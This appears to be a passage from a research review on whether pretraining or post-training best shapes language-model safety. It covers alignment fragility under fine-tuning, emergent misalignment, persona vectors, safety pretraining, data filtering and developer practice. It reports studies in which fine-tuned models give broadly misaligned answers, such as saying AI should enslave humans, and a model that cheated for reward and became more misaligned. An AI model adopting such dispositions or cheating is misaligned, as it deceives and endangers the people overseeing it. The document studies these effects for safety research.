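Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the alignment data, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses each. If someone adds a small third dataset, whose size relative to D₂ is l, Ji and colleagues prove that:

dγ₂/dl = Θ((|D₁|/|D₂|) · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. With the sizes above, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 140 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

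The proof assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues consider its main limitation. It also describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas real training goes through them in order and the latest data often has the most influence. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect alignment to be fragile, but it doesn't reliably predict how quickly alignment will fail.

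In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This is weak evidence that models revert to earlier behavior, because the loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are.

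The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

However, unsafe answers teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the decline may not be a return to behaviour learned in pretraining. Neutral data gives a cleaner test. After post-training, Tice and colleagues trained their models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. Hostile data can therefore undo alignment quickly even if ordinary training does not weaken it.

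### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw without warning the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

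Fine-tuning on secure code didn't make models broadly misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the code as well as the code itself. The misalignment isn't explained by models losing their tendency to refuse, because the models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned.

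The researchers also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it became misaligned more often than its post-trained counterpart. The exact rates are doubtful. The base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web program, where a misaligned answer can be hard to distinguish from more insecure code. But the result suggests that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on anything post-training adds.

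### The hypothesis that fine-tuning selects a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, an assistant that provides flawed code without warning is probably malicious or careless, so fine-tuning on such code makes that kind of character more likely, along with its other traits. This extends the mixture argument from prompts to training.

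Researchers have found signs of such characters inside models in several experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a component of GPT-4o's activations that makes the model misaligned when researchers strengthen it. They identified the component with a tool trained on the base model. In that model, quotations from morally questionable characters activate the component most.

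Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such components form. At 17 points in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, they had the model continue descriptions of an evil character and a harmless one. They took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a direction that they could later add to the model's activations. A usable "evil" direction appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Adding directions from early in pretraining still made the fully post-trained model's answers more evil, so post-training had not replaced them.

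*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning uses persona directions that already exist in a model's activations. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and took the directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

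This is strong evidence that the directions matter and that they exist before the harmful fine-tuning. But the model Nadaf tested had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show which earlier stage produced them. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so part of the protection may have come from blocking that learning.

Other work links these characters to the training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about people can transfer their traits to the assistant, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the assistant's character. The Anthropic researchers who ran the agent experiment had a model that cheated to earn reward and became more broadly misaligned. The broader misalignment disappeared when they used documents written like pretraining text to break the association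 between cheating and bad character. What cheating implies about a character therefore seems to depend on what the model has learned from text.

### Rival explanations

Narrow fine-tuning might instead weaken safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found some support for this when they fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. The better aligned a model was at the start, the more its alignment dropped (a correlation of −0.60). But weakened safety training can't easily explain why fine-tuning also affects base models, which have no safety training to lose. It also doesn't explain why training on the same flawed code does little damage when the user has asked for it.

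Schreiber and Goldstein also question how common the effect is. Only two of their 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had over 200 billion parameters. The original 20 per cent came from eight questions that the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, and the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, so Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early while keeping an average of 93 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

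Betley and colleagues concluded from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that early stopping wouldn't be enough, so the value of early stopping may depend on the model. Standard questions can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations seemed aligned on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. An early-stopped model needs testing in contexts like these before anyone can call it safe.

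A third explanation is that the weight changes that teach the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour, with no character involved. Nadaf's results are mixed. The first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, as the character hypothesis predicts. But a step on ordinary, harmless conversations moved it further still. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on insecure code, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

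The character hypothesis is also somewhat imprecise. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the hypothesis doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can fully explain what the model does.

### Inherited or assembled

The claim that emergent misalignment "comes from pretraining" can mean two things. One is that pretraining supplies the disposition, so that a harmful character is already present and fine-tuning only makes it dominant. The other is that pretraining supplies only neutral knowledge, such as how deception works and how villains talk, which a crime novelist also has without any tendency to commit murder. On this reading, fine-tuning creates the disposition by making the assistant act on that knowledge.

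Most of the interpretability evidence fits both claims. A model has to represent an evil character to predict what one will say, so an early "evil" direction shows that it can portray evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found directions for humour and flattery. Researchers can make a model act evil by strengthening a direction, but this doesn't show that it tends to act that way without the intervention. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an intermediate view, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many people's characters and the assistant inherits the values that come with them.

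*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified components in four open models that caused misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The search returned stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the components came from similar text in pretraining. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The training probably had to present the bad behaviour as the assistant's own, although the language model's phrasing may also have contributed.

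Tice and colleagues took four post-trained models that differed in their pretraining text and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text gave consistent protection. The model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI was as vulnerable as the rest. So if pretraining supplies the harmful character, it can do so without much text about AI, and Vetter and colleagues' villains are an obvious alternative source.

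*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data more directly, in an artificial world where each task had a normal and a misaligned version. For an easy task, the share of misaligned data in pretraining had little effect on how widely misalignment later spread. For a hard task, the spread seemed to depend on exposure to misaligned data during pretraining. However, the smallest share the researchers tried was 32.5 per cent, so every model had already seen misaligned data before later training.

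The evidence so far favours the second claim for emergent misalignment, since it takes substantial fine-tuning to make the assistant act like a villain the model already represents. The first claim has better support in the two-option test, where models with different pretraining kept different tendencies through the same post-training. Researchers could settle the question for emergent misalignment by pretraining two matched models, one without stories about villains, and counting how many examples of insecure code it takes to make each misaligned.

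## At which stage of training to intervene

Tice and colleagues added examples of aligned behavior to pretraining, and these still affected their model's choices after post-training. This is a reason to start safety work early, but redoing post-training costs a developer far less than redoing pretraining. The best stage to intervene depends on how thoroughly post-training can change a model, and on what a model fails to learn when harmful text is left out of pretraining.

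### The case for starting early

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early attempt to build safety into pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using a program that scored how offensive each sentence was. The most reliable of their methods, *conditional training*, keeps the offensive text but puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before every sentence:

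L = −Σ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is sentence i and cᵢ is its marker. When the model writes, the program supplies the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models that had ordinary pretraining first and then 1.6 billion tokens with the markers remained clearly more offensive.

Supporters of early intervention argue that changes made late in training are shallow. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, but changes nothing after that. An attacker who gets the model to begin with "Sure" then gets the rest of the answer as if there had been no safety training.

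However, not every late change is shallow. Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights happens after pretraining, and the strongest version protected as well as perfect filtering did. It also took a lot of compute, so late changes may often be shallow because developers use so little compute on them.

Early intervention may also affect how a model represents harm. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' activations to distinguish safe web pages from unsafe ones. The classifiers did best on models whose pretraining had included harmful text with warning labels from the start. Without the labels, starting early helped only slightly. The models whose activations separated the two kinds of page most clearly weren't the safest under ordinary sampling, so a model may represent the difference clearly without acting on it.

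Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, which is a good reason to want durable safeguards in an open-weight model. But mid-training and post-training also finish before release, so this is a reason to intervene during pretraining only where safeguards from that stage last longer. They did for facts about biology, but not for viral proteins.

### The case for waiting

Changes made late in training take little compute to revise. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues also tried adding aligned examples only in a final phase of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. If compute time is proportional to the number of tokens, that phase took less than 40 GPU-hours.

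In the comparison of timings, the model with this late phase chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, against 13.2 per cent for the model that had received aligned examples throughout. The late phase used about a tenth as much synthetic text. It also reduced general ability slightly less, with an average benchmark score of 47 per cent, compared with 45 for the model given aligned examples throughout and 49 for the unfiltered model. So a developer can get most of the benefit without restarting pretraining, at least on a test with two written options. But the late phase came before post-training, so this result doesn't show that post-training alone is enough.

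A filter also requires the developer to know about the hazard before training starts. According to Maier, Moonshot traced Kimi's hacking skill to particular data only after noticing that the skill rose with more post-training.

Adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. A company that filters out too much biology can train a separate version on the missing documents for trusted scientists, while one that filters out too little has to rely on unlearning or on safeguards around the model. This favours early filtering when the developer already suspects a serious hazard, even if its extent is unclear.

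The remaining argument for waiting is that a model may need to recognise harm to avoid it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from pretraining made models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at identifying it. If post-training relies on the model's ability to recognise toxicity, a cleaner base model could be harder to correct.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

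In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They kept this text constant and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, up to 25 per cent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's activations, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For concept i, the researchers measure the overlap as:

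Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept overlapped less with the others as the researchers added more data about it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text has no separate direction for it, and pushing the model away from toxicity disturbs other abilities too.

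The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about demographic groups. *Steering* pushes the model's activations away from the toxic direction during text generation.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% forum posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
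| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The forum posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. The benefit varied greatly between treatments. It was under two points for fine-tuning on chosen answers, the most familiar of these methods, and largest for steering.

Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering of the model trained on forum posts gave both a lower toxicity score and a lower loss on ordinary text (2.65 against 2.88) than strong steering of the model trained without them, so stronger steering alone doesn't explain the advantage. Steering became less effective again when forum posts made up more than 10 per cent of the training data.

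The researchers also searched for strings of text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of requests with the clean model and 38.5 per cent with the other model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be chance. The evidence is much better for offensive language than for resistance to attack.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

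A developer can teach a model about harm without leaving abusive text as it is. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a classifier to score web pages from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful, then prepared three kinds of replacement text with language models:

1. Pages scoring 1 to 3 became explanations with context. For example, a caption on a photograph of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
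2. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone asks for harmful help and an assistant refuses and gives a reason.
3. Those refusals then became educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

The researchers pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training, which included refusal training. The models then complied with very few harmful requests. But after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful, compliance varied with how the models had been pretrained. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

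| Pretraining text | Complied |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational articles | 20.0% |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model slightly more compliant. Most of the improvement came from adding refusals and moral lessons, the kind of material developers normally use in post-training. The better models were therefore trained on more safety material, as well as earlier, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the timing.

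Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text during pretraining. As the model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then chooses among the rest by ordinary probability. This reduced compliance to about 8 per cent after the mathematics training, compared with about 30 per cent when the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning. The later-tagged model also had standard pretraining, without the rewritten text, which may account for part of the gap.

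### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining

All of these interventions began at the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues used the same materials to test later starting points, pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewritten pages, refusals and educational articles from the start. Two others trained only on safe text at first and received the new material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. The fourth trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering. They ran the experiment with and without warning tags.

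Under ordinary sampling, where the program chooses each token from the ten most probable, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the safe-only model was the least safe. The pattern was similar after post-training. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 per cent protected best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 per cent was best at all three stages.

The safe-only model had never seen harmful subjects handled with care, so it may not have learned how to respond when a prompt raised one. But it was also the only model whose pretraining contained no refusals, which alone could explain why it complied more often. The comparison in *Safety Pretraining* between ordinary web text and pages scoring 0 is cleaner, because neither contained the added refusals. In that comparison, removing harmful text raised compliance by only 5 points.

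Sam and colleagues suggest that a delayed start helps because the model first learns language and general facts, and can then connect safety lessons to what it already knows. A model that gets the lessons too early might learn only superficial cues. An early start should help SafeBeam, however, because it depends on the model accurately linking the tag to harmful text, which the model can learn better with more practice.

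This account doesn't explain every result. The researchers also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent resisted these attacks much better than the one that started at 0. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

The main confound is that an earlier start also meant more safety material:

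| Start of interventions | Tokens after the start | Average on seven benchmarks | Trivia questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety material didn't consistently produce safer models, so quantity can't be the only cause. This doesn't show how much timing matters, because more material could help while an early start hurts, and the two effects would partly cancel out. With SafeBeam, an early start was usually best, so quantity alone could explain the result.

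The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models retain what they learn early. All three models that received the safety material kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so none went through a long period without it. A better test would give each model the same amount of safety material in a different part of pretraining. The DETER experiments did keep the amount of suppression equal, and starting late produced more resistance.

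Deleting unsafe pages may make a model worse at trivia. The safe-only model answered less than half as many trivia questions as the model that received rewritten pages from the start. Rewriting may preserve facts that a filter would remove, such as those in pages about wars and crimes. The average across all seven benchmarks differed much less.

### Does ignorance protect only against knowledge?

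Compliance rose slightly after filtering, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' speculation that filtering can keep a model from acquiring precise knowledge but not dispositions.

Their tests of the models from *Safety Pretraining* support the proposal. Models pretrained on filtered text didn't consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than those pretrained on unfiltered text, and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour still made them misbehave. The proposal predicts this, since an attacker who wants a rude or compliant model doesn't need to supply any rare facts.

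Removing text from the training data can change a model's dispositions. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most documents about AI, their model chose the misaligned action less often, even after post-training. Korbak and colleagues also found that filtering reduced offensive output. Filtering can therefore weaken a disposition, but it doesn't make the disposition hard to teach again. It also doesn't durably remove all knowledge, since models quickly relearned information about viral proteins.

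A model also doesn't always need to know much about a harmful subject to refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions despite knowing little medicine, and a model could probably learn to refuse requests for weapons in the same way. Offensive language may be different, because a model that can't tell which words are insulting has trouble avoiding them.

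The attack rates count attempts to comply, and an attempt by a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may be useless. Suppose a filtered model complies with 44 per cent of dangerous requests and answers 5 per cent of those correctly, while an unfiltered one complies with 39 per cent and answers half of those correctly. The filtered model gives a correct dangerous answer to about 2 per cent of all requests, and the unfiltered one to about 20 per cent. Accepting a small rise in compliance for a large fall in knowledge would be reasonable for weapons, but not for harassment, where almost any attempt does harm.

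Some hazards combine a harmful disposition with the knowledge to act on it. A model disposed to deceive its developers would do so more successfully if it knew how they monitor it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, and adding examples of good behaviour. This combination is sensible because the filter would target precise knowledge and the examples would target the disposition, but neither group tested it.

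### What developers report doing

Most developers remove some harmful text before pretraining, usually with simple rules. Sam and colleagues describe the common practice as blocking certain web addresses and pages that contain explicit profanity. According to Chen and colleagues, Google pretrained PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, on data with markers similar to those used in conditional training. Filters aimed at weapons knowledge are more specialised.

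Anthropic has published an experiment with one. Chen and colleagues, who work there, trained a small classifier to find material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one with the flagged documents and one without. Accuracy on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the filter removed a third of the performance above chance:

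1 − (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores for prose, code and general academic subjects did not fall significantly. A more aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment tells us little about how the filter would affect a model that had much more of the dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice questions also can't show how much less useful the filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

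They also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. A large model prompted to recognise weapons material scored best on artificial test documents, but when the researchers used it to double-check the small classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly increased performance on the weapons questions. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

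The experiment doesn't show that Anthropic filters the data for its commercial models this way. Anthropic describes pretraining Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large, diverse datasets, then doing substantial post-training to align its behaviour with a written constitution. On that account, Anthropic shapes the model's dispositions mainly after pretraining. For dangerous knowledge, the company has also relied on safeguards around its models. O'Brien and colleagues recall that in 2025 it activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain such weapons. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

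Developers of open-weight models can't rely on safeguards around the model. The developers of Evo 2 filtered out virus genomes before pretraining, while Moonshot removed security material from later stages of training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the decision came amid concern that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

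Moonshot measured a modest fall in Kimi's success at exploiting flaws, but the effect on legitimate users is unclear. The company argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Those defenders need some of the skills that the filter was meant to reduce. The comparison that Maier reports covers only attacks, so it doesn't show whether Kimi also became worse at finding and repairing flaws. Maier says even this much disclosure is rare and suggests asking other developers for the same comparison.
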